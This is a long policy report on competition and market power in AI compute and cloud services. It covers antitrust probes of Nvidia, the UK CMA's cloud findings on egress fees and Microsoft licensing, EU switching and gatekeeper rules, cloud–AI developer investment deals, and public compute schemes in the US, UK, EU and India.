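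In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open AI models, for $12.9 billion. This is an ordinary takeover, so the Justice Department can try to block it. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), officials want to know whether it would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and hurt its rivals. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open. It could keep that promise and still favour itself, for example by making sure that new models run well on its own chips before they run well on AMD's. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

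### The French, American and Chinese investigations

France is furthest along in investigating Nvidia. Officials raided the company's French offices in September 2023 as part of an inquiry into cloud computing, and later opened a case on Nvidia itself. In a 2024 study, the French authority warned about the industry's dependence on CUDA. Its head of investigations said in July 2026 that "we are nearing the end of the investigation", but gave no date for a ruling, as Stanciuc reports in *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (2026). The case was still open in late October. The authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. For Nvidia, 10% of revenue from the last two quarters alone would be more than $21 billion.

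The Justice Department's broader investigation, which began under President Biden, covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips. *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) describes it as continuing alongside the Hugging Face review. It has not led to charges, which may be partly because customers are reluctant to complain about a company whose chips they will still need.

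China's case against Nvidia dates back to the company's purchase of Mellanox. China's market regulator approved the deal in April 2020 on seven conditions, two of them secret. One public condition required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers. In December 2024 the regulator opened an investigation into whether Nvidia had broken the conditions. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated China's antimonopoly law and said it would investigate further.

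China approved the merger on the condition that Nvidia sell to Chinese companies, but the United States has since forbidden it to sell them its best products. Nvidia can hardly satisfy both governments, and a fine would in effect punish it for obeying American law. The case also looks partly political because China's regulator announced its finding during trade talks with Washington.

The secret conditions may have covered more than competition. On 2 December 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said that Nvidia had agreed not to move critical technology to the United States to win China's approval. According to *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026), Nvidia's top lawyer disclosed this to Congress in private. Moolenaar did not identify the technology or say whether the promise still applies, and Nvidia declined to comment. If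 the account is right, China used a merger review to control where technology goes, which governments normally do through export controls.

### Choosing a remedy

At the FTC panel, Sitaraman listed the usual remedies for a bottleneck. The most drastic is structural separation, which would limit a company to certain lines of business. An authority could bar Nvidia from owning stakes in cloud companies or developing its own AI models without affecting its chips. Splitting its networking business from its processors would be much riskier, because much of the rack's speed comes from designing the two as one product.

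Another option is a non-discrimination rule, which would make Nvidia offer similar customers similar terms. This would address Quinn's complaint about favouritism, but it would be hard to enforce alongside export controls, under which sellers are supposed to turn away customers whose explanations are implausible. Nvidia could refuse a neocloud for also buying from AMD but cite a suspicious ownership structure, and an outsider would have trouble telling which reason was real. The rule would work better if Nvidia had to record its reasons for each refusal and show them to the authority.

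Interoperability rules look more promising. An authority could strike out the CUDA licence term against translation, stop Nvidia from making GPU buyers take its networking equipment too, and require it to publish enough technical detail for other companies' switches to work with its GPUs. These measures would take nothing away from existing customers. They would do little about a shortage of memory or packaging, however, because a developer who can easily switch to another chip still has to find one for sale.

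## Assessing market power in cloud computing

In October 2023, after its own study, the UK communications regulator Ofcom referred the cloud market to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA investigated whether Amazon, Microsoft and other cloud companies face enough competition, and on 31 July 2025 it concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well.

British customers spent £10.5 billion on these services in 2024, according to the CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025). If prices were 5% above the competitive level, customers would overpay by about £500 million a year. The CMA gave that figure only as an illustration, and found that some prices had risen while others had fallen. Profits are better evidence of market power. Microsoft and Amazon had earned returns well above their cost of capital, the return investors require, for several years.

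### Market shares and the concentration index

The CMA divided the market into infrastructure services, such as rented processing and storage, and platform services, which are tools for building and running applications. It published market shares only as ranges. These cover the UK and the European Economic Area together, so shares for the UK alone may differ somewhat.

Economists often summarise such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

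index = (share of firm 1)² + (share of firm 2)² + …

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms much more weight than small ones.

| Market (2024) | Microsoft | Amazon | Google | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure services | 30–40% | 30–40% | 5–10% | 1,825 to 3,400 |
| Platform services | 20–30% | 10–20% | 5–10% | 525 to 1,800 |

The lower figures use the bottom of each range and assume that countless tiny firms share the rest of the market. The higher figures use the top of each range and assume that the other firms are almost as large as Google. For infrastructure, that means one more firm with 10%:

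40² + 40² + 10² + 10² = 3,400

American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800. Infrastructure services exceed that threshold across the full ranges of possible market shares, though only just at the bottom. Platform services could be anywhere from unconcentrated to right at the threshold. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is between three and five and a half for infrastructure.

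The index can't show whether a market is changing. Microsoft's share of infrastructure has grown since 2020 while Amazon's has shrunk, but if the two swapped shares, the index would stay the same. It also doesn't measure how easily customers can switch suppliers. Two large suppliers may compete hard if their customers are always ready to switch, so the CMA also examined what keeps customers from switching.

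These shares are a poor guide to who controls rented AI chips. The CMA found that renting AI chips was not a substitute for ordinary cloud infrastructure, and that most customers renting them were AI developers. It concluded that AI had not yet changed cloud competition much, but expected it to matter more later. The CMA based this conclusion on evidence from 2025 or earlier, and a competition authority starting now would probably want to treat AI compute as a separate market.

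### The cost of leaving

Fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year. Some are presumably satisfied with their provider, but the CMA also found financial and technical barriers to switching. Providers charge egress fees for moving data out of their systems. Each cloud also has its own features and interfaces, and staff who know one cloud may not know another.

Amazon's standard list price for sending data out over the internet starts at 9 cents a gigabyte and falls in steps to 5 cents. For a petabyte, or a million gigabytes, the fee is:

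(10,000 × $0.09) + (40,000 × $0.085) + (100,000 × $0.07) + (850,000 × $0.05) = $53,800

Storing a petabyte with Amazon costs over $20,000 a month, and moving it out costs the customer the equivalent of two or three months' storage.

Rewriting software can cost far more than the egress fee. If the customer has built its systems around Amazon's own database and security tools, and ten engineers need a year to adapt them at $200,000 each, the work costs $2 million, about 37 times the fee. If AI coding agents did three-quarters of the work for almost nothing, the remaining $500,000 would still be nine times the fee. The fee would be the larger cost only if one engineer could do the job within about three months.

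The CMA's own figures also suggest that egress fees are a modest part of the cost of leaving a cloud provider. For the average customer, moving all its data once would cost no more than 5% of its annual cloud spending in each of three years, or up to 10% if it paid all at once. Small customers would pay proportionally more.

The CMA calculated these figures by working out what real customers would pay to move all the data they stored. The CMA's *Appendix M* explains why it didn't add up the fees customers had paid. A customer who finds the fee too high leaves its data where it is and pays no fee, so low spending on egress could mean either that fees are low or that they are high enough to stop customers from moving their data.

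Amazon and Microsoft objected that many customers negotiate discounts. They also wanted the average to give more weight to big spenders, which would have lowered it. Their weighting is better for estimating how much of the market's revenue is locked in, but the CMA's simple average more closely reflects what a typical small business faces. Oracle, a smaller rival, objected that a $10 million bill is a shock even when it looks small as a percentage.

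Egress fees can matter more to a customer that uses two clouds at once. Sending a petabyte from one to the other every month costs about $646,000 a year at list price. According to an internal document in the CMA's *Appendix P*, one provider considered abolishing its fees to become the "no lock-in cloud", but decided that the change would cost too much and that competitors could easily match it. This is fairly strong evidence that cloud companies know the fees help keep customers.

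AI developers usually have less reason to worry about egress fees. A training set of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 terabytes and would cost $5,000 to move, less than the price of renting 1,000 H100s for an hour in 2023. A finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, would cost about $180 to move. Long contracts, software tuned for particular chips and a shortage of capacity elsewhere are more likely to keep an AI developer with its current provider.

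Ofcom's *Cloud services market study final report* warned that discounts for customers who commit to a certain level of spending could encourage them to stay with one provider, but the CMA later found that competitors could profitably match these discounts. The CMA also cleared the free credits that large cloud providers give to new customers, though it warned that bigger credits might cause harm in future.

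### Microsoft's software licences

Many companies depend on Microsoft programs such as Windows Server and the database SQL Server. They can run these programs on Microsoft's own cloud, Azure, or on a competitor's cloud. If they use a competitor's cloud, the competitor usually has to buy licences from Microsoft.

The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charged Amazon and Google more for a licence than it charged its own cloud customers for the same product. Suppose Amazon pays £100 and an Azure customer pays £80. To match Microsoft's total price, Amazon then has to charge £20 less for the rest of its service. Microsoft also withheld some products from Amazon and Google, and most customers could not use their existing licences on those clouds.

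Some of the programs were much more common on Azure than on the other two clouds. That is weak evidence by itself, since a company that likes Microsoft's software may also like its cloud. The wholesale prices are stronger evidence, because even an efficient competitor has little control over them.

Microsoft replied that the decision "misses the mark again", and that the cloud market had "never been so dynamic and competitive". Amazon said the CMA had disregarded clear evidence of strong competition, according to Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (2025). The CMA's findings on switching and profits suggest that the companies treat existing customers badly, even though record investment and fast growth show that they are competing for new business.

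Amazon's better argument is that cloud providers compete for each project, so a customer can start its next one elsewhere without moving the old ones. Large customers do use several clouds, but the CMA found that they spent most of their money with one provider and that few small customers used more than one.

Microsoft also complained that the CMA's recommendations left out Google. CISPE (2025), a trade association for cloud providers in Europe, made the same complaint, since Google is much bigger than any European provider. Leaving Google out makes sense for general cloud services, where it had at most a 10% share. It would be harder to justify for AI compute, because Google designs its own AI chips and supplies some of the leading developers.

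The CMA's summary mentions no dissent among the four panel members who ran the investigation. In *Perfect is the enemy of good*, the GW Competition & Innovation Lab asked whether the CMA risked intervening too much in pursuit of a more perfect market.

### Promises in place of designation

The panel recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft strategic market status, and ordered no remedies itself. Strategic market status lets the CMA impose conduct rules on a powerful digital firm and revise them as the market changes. The panel thought designation was the only effective way to deal with all the problems it had found.

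In March 2026 the board decided against opening those investigations for the time being. Its chair, Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business, took no part in the decision. Amazon and Microsoft had offered a number of changes, which the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists:

- British customers who switch pay no egress fees for at least 180 days, even if they move only one service. Microsoft had previously allowed 60 days and Amazon 90.
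- Customers who use several clouds pay no more than it costs the provider to move their data.
- The two companies connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.
- Competitors get a formal way to ask for technical information and better links.

The law firm Macfarlanes questioned whether the CMA was making enough use of its new powers, in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. The commitments don't bind the companies, so the CMA can't fine them for breaking one. But Amazon and Microsoft agreed to write the egress terms into customers' contracts, which customers can enforce themselves. A formal investigation would also have taken months before any conduct rules could begin. The board's choice was reasonable for egress fees, but it left the more expensive technical barriers to further negotiation.

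Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* that by October 2026 both companies had dropped the switching fees and begun linking their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move whole systems from one cloud to another. In November it asked developers for evidence on both problems, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026). The CMA plans another update in spring 2027 and could still open a full investigation.

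Microsoft had made no material progress on licensing, so in May 2026 the CMA opened a strategic market status investigation into its business software. In October the CMA proposed to designate the company, and its final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). Designation alone would not change prices, because the CMA would still have to write conduct rules and consult on them. Stanciuc reports that licensing to competing clouds is among the first issues the CMA wants to examine. The new rules could therefore help Amazon's cloud, even though Amazon is one of the two companies the CMA found to have market power.

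### Europe's right to switch

The EU's Data Act gives cloud customers a legal right to switch providers. Since September 2025, providers have had to let a customer start switching after at most two months' notice, and normally complete the move within 30 days. A provider that shows this is technically impossible can take up to seven months. Infrastructure providers must also take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results on its new cloud. Other cloud services must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data.

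Until 12 January 2027 a provider may charge a departing customer no more than the switch costs the provider, and from that date it may not charge for the switch at all. A European customer who leaves Amazon will then avoid the $53,800 fee for a petabyte but will still have to pay its own engineers. A customer that sends data between two clouds every month may still have to pay for the transfers, because the Act allows charges at cost for using clouds in parallel. Penalties for ending a contract early also remain lawful.

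The Act covers small providers as well as large ones, but companies don't necessarily extend its benefits to Britain. According to the CMA's *Appendix N*, IBM said it would charge EU customers at cost until January 2027 and nothing after that. British customers would not get the at-cost rate. Amazon's and Microsoft's promises partly fill this gap, but only for their own customers.

### The Digital Markets Act decision

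The EU has also placed special duties on the two largest providers, Amazon and Microsoft. The Digital Markets Act sets rules for "gatekeepers", companies that control important routes between businesses and their customers. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft were gatekeepers in cloud computing, and on 8 December 2026 it designated both (European Commission, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Their cloud services are the first that the law covers.

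Neither AWS nor Azure met the Digital Markets Act's numerical thresholds, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). One threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, which suits a social network better than a cloud service whose direct customers are businesses. The Commission relied instead on the two services' importance to other companies and their nearly two decades as market leaders, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026).

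The companies have until June 2027 to comply. Kirkwood (2026) writes in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* that they will have to make data easier to move and let customers switch between software services offered through their clouds. The Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

It is unclear how much these duties will achieve, because the EU wrote most of them with app stores, search engines and social networks in mind. The Commission is still investigating whether the Act can deal with unfair practices in cloud computing, and originally aimed to finish around May 2027. It may then update the duties, just as the companies are due to start complying with the current ones.

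*EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to challenge its designation as a gatekeeper in court, and that Microsoft again objects that Google was not designated. An appeal doesn't suspend an EU decision unless the court orders it, so Amazon should prepare to comply while it appeals.

The Data Act will probably help customers sooner than the gatekeeper rules will, because its ban on switching charges is clear and only weeks away. The designation proposed in Britain would deal more directly with Microsoft's licence prices than either of them.

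### The American inquiry

In the United States, the FTC opened an inquiry in late 2024 into Microsoft's cloud computing, software licensing, security products and AI. By February 2026 the agency was reportedly sending formal demands for information to Microsoft's competitors, but it had not brought a case.

The American inquiry covers much of the same conduct as the British one, but the FTC has a harder task because it would have to show that Microsoft broke the law. The CMA could recommend remedies after finding only that features of the market harmed competition. The CMA's evidence on wholesale prices could help the FTC decide where to look, but the FTC would need its own data to prove harm in an American market.

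### Investments that come back as cloud spending

In January 2025, FTC staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The agreements required the developers to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in a developer, which must spend $800 million of it on the investor's cloud services. If those services cost $400 million to provide, the investor has effectively paid $600 million for a stake worth $1 billion. An investor without a cloud business would pay the full $1 billion. Other cloud companies also lose the chance to compete for the $800 million, even if their services are better or cheaper.

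The staff also found that some agreements gave the investor exclusive rights, for example to supply computing power or sell access to models. A third concern was that cloud partners could see confidential details of the developers' technology and finances, which might help them design better chips or build competing models.

These arrangements gave start-ups compute they could not otherwise have afforded, and a cloud company that knows how a developer trains its models can design chips to suit them. The CMA reviewed all three partnerships as possible mergers in 2024 and 2025 and found that none qualified for a full investigation under British merger law.

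The partnerships have since become much larger and less exclusive.

| Partnership | Cloud company's investment | Developer's commitment to buy cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI, October 2025 | About $13 billion committed earlier | A further $250 billion |
| Microsoft and Anthropic, November 2025 | Up to $5 billion | $30 billion |
| Amazon and OpenAI, February 2026 | Up to $50 billion | A further $100 billion over eight years |
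| Amazon and Anthropic, April 2026 | Up to $25 billion more | Over $100 billion over ten years |

In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's new computing contracts first. Six months later, it gave up its exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud. OpenAI now also buys compute from Amazon, Oracle and others, while Anthropic uses all three of the largest clouds. Each developer can therefore threaten to take its next contract elsewhere, which makes exclusivity a smaller concern than it was at the time of the FTC staff report.

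The spending commitments are a bigger concern than before. In all four deals, the developer has promised to spend at least twice what the cloud company is investing. The developer therefore has to raise most of the money from customers or other investors, and will owe it even if a competitor later offers cheaper compute. A new cloud company can't easily win business that the largest buyers have promised to others for up to ten years.

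The information problem also remains. Microsoft keeps rights to use OpenAI's technology until 2032, and Amazon and Google sell Anthropic's models alongside their own. A competition authority could require cloud companies to prevent their teams that build competing models from seeing what the companies learn as suppliers. That would be much less disruptive than making them sell their stakes.

### Specialised AI clouds

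Specialised AI clouds, or neoclouds, are the best evidence that the three largest cloud companies can't control access to AI compute by themselves. CoreWeave, the best known, started out mining cryptocurrency and now rents out Nvidia chips from its own data centres. Its revenue grew from $229 million in 2023 to $1.9 billion in 2024. To grow that fast, it must have overcome the barriers to entry that the CMA described.

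But CoreWeave offers a much narrower range of services than Amazon or Microsoft, so a retailer that wants databases, payment systems and office software from one provider can't easily use it instead. The missing services matter much less to a company that wants 10,000 GPUs to train a model. Neoclouds have therefore increased competition much more in AI compute than in the general services where the CMA found the main problems.

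Many of their customers are also their competitors. In 2024 Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue, and the two largest customers together provided 77%. Applying the concentration index to CoreWeave's customers gives at least:

62² + 15² = 4,069

By this measure, CoreWeave's customer base was more concentrated than the infrastructure market, even at the top of the CMA's ranges for that market. Losing Microsoft would have cost CoreWeave most of its revenue, so it was poorly placed to compete aggressively for Microsoft's customers.

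CoreWeave later found other large customers. In 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $22.4 billion with OpenAI and $14.2 billion with Meta. Together these equalled about two-thirds of the $55.6 billion in contracted future revenue it reported that September. This made CoreWeave less dependent on Microsoft, but it still relied on a handful of companies. Other neoclouds have also won large customers. Nebius and IREN, for instance, both signed contracts worth billions of dollars with Microsoft in 2025.

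Large contracts help neoclouds borrow money to buy chips, since lenders trust customers like Microsoft or Meta to pay. But relying on these contracts leaves neoclouds vulnerable if a customer doesn't renew. In the third quarter of 2025, interest equaled about 23% of CoreWeave's revenue. A company with that much debt can't wait long for new customers or cut its prices by much.

Neoclouds also depend heavily on Nvidia, which supplies nearly all their chips and helps finance some of these companies. Amazon and Google have an alternative because they design chips of their own.

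When an authority measures shares of AI compute, it should consider who controls the capacity as well as who owns the data center. If a neocloud owns 100,000 chips and leases 62,000 of them to Microsoft under a multiyear contract, other customers can compete for only 38,000. Counting all 100,000 as independent of Microsoft would make the market look much more competitive than it is for a developer trying to rent chips today.

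## Widening access to computing power

Competition remedies mainly help customers who can already afford to rent AI chips. Many university labs and young companies can't, so several governments now supply compute themselves or pay part of the cost. Others are considering new obligations for private suppliers, or subsidies for new domestic suppliers.

### Public computing schemes

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers time on federal supercomputers, along with cloud credits, data and models from companies, rather than running one big cluster of its own. The National Science Foundation (NSF) counts over 800 research projects since the pilot began in 2024. In September 2026, NSF committed $35 million over five years to a permanent operations centre, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026). The money is for running the scheme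 rather than buying chips. Even if the centre spent all of it on H200s, it could buy only about 230 a year.

NAIRR's awards are small by industry standards. The Nobel-winning chemist David Baker's project received 5,000 hours on a Texas supercomputer, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. If each hour covers a machine with three GPUs, that is 15,000 chip-hours, about half a percent of what DeepSeek used to train V3. But an award that size can support a lot of science, since a training run the size of AlphaFold 2's takes only about 2,300 H100-hours.

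Britain built its own machines for its AI Research Resource. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, each of which combines an H100-class GPU with a CPU. If it did nothing else for a year, it could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run about 17 times. The government has promised to expand the whole resource twentyfold by 2030.

The EU has 19 "AI factories", which are supercomputing centres with support staff for companies and researchers. EuroHPC JU, the public body that runs them, puts the investment at €2.6 billion. The biggest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips and also does other scientific work.

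India's government subsidises the use of chips owned by private cloud companies. The companies bid to offer them, and the government pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill. The average winning bid was 115 rupees an hour, which the full subsidy would cut to 69, according to a government answer in the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2025). Outlook Respawn's *India GPU Rental Market Grows as AI Compute Access Lags* (2026) reports that users now pay about $0.67 an hour on average and $0.95 for the more expensive chips.

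| Scheme | Chips | Users | Price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | Spread across many partners' systems | Over 800 projects since 2024 | Free to approved projects |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | 5,448 in Isambard-AI | Researchers and smaller companies | Free to approved projects |
| AI factories (EU) | About 24,000 in JUPITER | Researchers, public bodies and companies | Free for many approved projects |
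| IndiaAI | 38,231 on offer | 190 approved projects | About $0.67 on average |

India's national AI programme has added 38,231 GPUs, nearly four times its original target of 10,000, and approved 190 projects, according to New Kerala's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). But Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reported in March that users were running only a fifth of the GPUs, or roughly 7,600. Telecom Live attributed this to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money. Even at $0.95 per GPU-hour, repeating DeepSeek's V3 training run would cost a start-up about $2.7 million.

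Unused chips cost the Indian government little, because it pays only a share of actual bills. This may partly explain why the whole IndiaAI programme had received only about $41 million of its $1.07 billion budget by February 2026, according to figures from veda.ng (2026). Providers might have bought some of the chips on offer without the subsidy, so it may have added fewer chips to India's supply than the number on offer.

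A single commercial cluster is far bigger than any of these machines. Colossus, the predecessor of SpaceX's Colossus 2, had about 200,000 Nvidia chips in early 2025, over eight times as many as JUPITER and 37 times as many as Isambard-AI. Public schemes of this size can support research and small companies, but they can't give anyone an alternative to the hyperscalers for training a frontier model.

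Each of Europe's planned "gigafactories" must have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). If the comparison is with JUPITER, that means 72,000 to 96,000 chips. The chips will be much faster than those in the first Colossus, but by the time the sites open, the leading American clusters will have newer chips too.

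Industry-led groups will build and own up to seven AI gigafactories, and governments will buy computing time from them. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* gives the public contribution as €10 billion. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), this should attract more than €20 billion of private money, because a guaranteed customer makes it easier to borrow. Most of the public money is to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

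EuroHPC originally wanted all bids by 12 November 2026, but it extended the deadline to February 2027 for one of the two categories because national governments needed more time to approve their contributions. The winners then have about 18 months to start operating, so the first sites are unlikely to open before the second half of 2028. If the contracts fix prices years ahead, governments could pay more than the market rate as computing gets cheaper. They could also pay for computing hours that nobody uses, a risk that India's system largely leaves with the cloud companies.

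### Duties on private suppliers

A government can also make existing suppliers serve more people. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) treats AI as a stack of industries, from chips and cloud services to models and applications, in which a powerful company at one level can favour its own business at another. It proposes borrowing from the law on networks and utilities, alongside industrial policy and publicly owned alternatives.

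A non-discrimination duty could make a cloud company treat its own AI division like any other customer. This is fairly simple when there is spare capacity, but the duty would not create more chips, so in a shortage the regulator would have to choose how to ration them. If a provider has 10,000 chips and customers want 25,000, an equal cut would give each customer 40% of its order. A developer that needs 8,000 chips for a training run would then get 3,200, and the run would take two and a half times as long. A queue would favour whoever asked first, and an auction would favour the richest customers.

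The mildest form of separation would require a cloud company to run its AI division as a separate unit with its own accounts. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* describes stronger versions, such as barring cloud companies from the market for general AI models or making technology companies sell their cloud businesses. Google would be the hardest to split, because it designs its chips, data centres and models to work together. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that such integration can bring real technical benefits, but warn that companies have a financial reason to exaggerate those benefits, so a regulator would need its own engineers.

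Full utility regulation would go further and control prices. The regulator would add up a provider's costs, allow a reasonable profit, and set the rate to match. For AI chips, the rate would depend heavily on how long the regulator assumes they last. Recovering the price of a $30,000 chip takes about $1.14 an hour over three years, or $0.68 over five, before power, buildings and staff. If the regulator assumed five years and the chips were obsolete after three, the provider would lose money and stop buying them.

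In *How to Regulate the Cloud*, Ramzanali (2025) drafts American legislation that includes separation and non-discrimination rules. He points out that the three largest providers have two-thirds of the cloud market, about the same share as the top three American broadband companies and a little more than the top three airlines. The comparison also weakens the case for regulation, because the US stopped setting air fares decades ago and a court struck down its latest neutrality rules for broadband in 2025. A high market share alone doesn't justify regulating a business as if it were an electricity company.

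Opponents say these duties would deter investment. Discourse Magazine argues that neutrality rules and bans on integrated services ignore how business customers benefit from those services. The App Association's *Antitrust at a Crossroads* (2025) reports that aggressive talk about mergers has already lowered the valuations of young companies. However, the association represents technology firms, and many other things affect valuations.

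The deals between clouds and AI developers are better evidence for this objection. Microsoft and Amazon have committed up to $93 billion to OpenAI and Anthropic in the partnerships described earlier. Under a ban on such stakes, the developers would have had to find that money elsewhere. They might have found much of it, but probably not all on such good terms.

Narechania and Sitaraman reply that dominant companies can deter investment too. Investors have less reason to back a new product if a cloud company can copy it and sell it alongside its other services, and several software companies have accused Amazon of doing so. Both effects are plausible, and neither side has shown which is larger for AI compute. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that hyperscalers seem to win an even larger share of business from AI developers than from ordinary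 cloud customers, but that smaller providers still attract investment. That favours starting with non-discrimination rules and separate accounts, which a regulator can reverse much more easily than a break-up.

### Building a supply at home

European governments also worry about depending on American suppliers, even those that behave fairly. European companies had about 29% of Europe's cloud market in 2017, and their share has fallen since, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026 to help reverse this decline. Digital Policy Alert's *Access to cloud and data markets across the EU and the US* (2026) listed the Act as under deliberation that month. EU laws of this size often take more than a year to pass.

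The act would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels, according to Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*. The first level requires infrastructure in the EU. The second requires proof of independence from foreign governments, and the third requires European ownership, control and staff. The fourth requires the whole supply chain to be free from foreign interference. An American hyperscaler could meet the first level by building in Frankfurt but would struggle to meet the third.

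On a strict reading, no data centre with Nvidia chips could meet the top level, since American rules on re-exports and changes of use still apply after the chips reach Europe. The gigafactories have the same problem. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity* (2026) reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure hardware for these "sovereign" sites. European ownership would still help if an American cloud company cut off a customer, but not much if Washington stopped the supply of chips.

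The German industry association KI Bundesverband (2026) wants the EU to reject any gigafactory bid that a non-European hyperscaler dominates. That would keep public money from strengthening the market leaders, but it would also exclude the companies with the most experience building at this scale.

Critics say that sovereignty rules raise costs. Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) criticizes the act for adding to an already complex patchwork of procurement law. A public body that can't accept the cheapest bid will also tend to pay more. How much more is unclear, and a government may reasonably pay extra for a service it can't do without. The case for paying extra is weaker for a university that just wants as much computing time as possible.

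The Commission also wants to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). That requires growth of 25% a year over five years, or 17% a year over seven. Epoch AI found that the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. Newer chips do more with the same electricity, so Europe's compute would grow faster than its data-centre capacity, but its share of the world total could still shrink.

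Chip subsidies work more slowly. The US offered $39 billion in manufacturing grants under its 2022 CHIPS Act, including up to $6.6 billion for TSMC's factories in Arizona. The EU set a target of 20% of world chip production by 2030, but its auditors estimated in 2025 that it would reach only 11.7%. The Commission proposed a revised European Chips Act alongside the cloud act, to make it easier for the EU to invest directly in projects that span several countries.

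Higher factory costs don't have to make AI chips much more expensive. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona cost 5% to 20% more than those from Taiwan. If a $30,000 chip costs $7,500 to make and memory accounts for two-thirds of that, a 20% increase in the other costs adds $500, less than 2% of the price. Local factories are therefore a fairly cheap way to protect against losing access to Taiwan's factories. They do little for a start-up that can't afford Nvidia's prices, and they don't relieve a memory shortage.

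### Where security and competition rules conflict

Export controls can undo some of this work by making it harder for new cloud companies to buy chips. The November 2026 rule, for example, exempts American companies from the licence requirement it introduced for Singapore and four other countries. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) calls the result a "two-tier operating environment". Amazon can fill a data centre in Singapore with advanced chips while a local competitor waits for a licence, even if neither has a Chinese customer. Singapore's government is asking the US government for "trusted access" for Singaporean companies.

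The advantage could be large because American cloud companies now own relatively little of the region's capacity. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, finds that only 16% of data centres in Southeast Asia are "self-built", meaning the operator built them for its own use. Landlords such as American investment firms, regional conglomerates and Chinese-linked companies own the rest. She estimates that 32%, and at most 63%, of capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China through owners or tenants. If those tenants leave, the hyperscalers could take over much of the space, but she lists this only as a possibility to watch for.

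The exemption may not let the hyperscalers dominate the market. They still need a licence to supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies from overseas data centres. Local providers can get licences too, and the UAE's deal shows that Washington will sometimes give foreign companies similar treatment. American officials can also investigate a company more easily if it has an American parent.

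But nationality is a poor test of who can be trusted with chips. In the largest smuggling case so far, prosecutors have charged a co-founder of an American server maker. BIS could instead offer the exemption to any operator that agrees to regular audits, location checks and reporting on its customers. That would address the same risk and let a careful Malaysian company compete with Amazon.

Customer checks also cost small providers proportionally more. A compliance team that costs $2 million a year would take 2% of the revenue of a company that earns $100 million, but 0.002% of the revenue of one that earns $100 billion. In Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* (2025), a lobbyist for technology companies said that American firms could end up "chasing ownership records". A former congressional staff member who now works for a supply-chain company replied in the same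 article that the ownership rule gave companies the clarity they needed.

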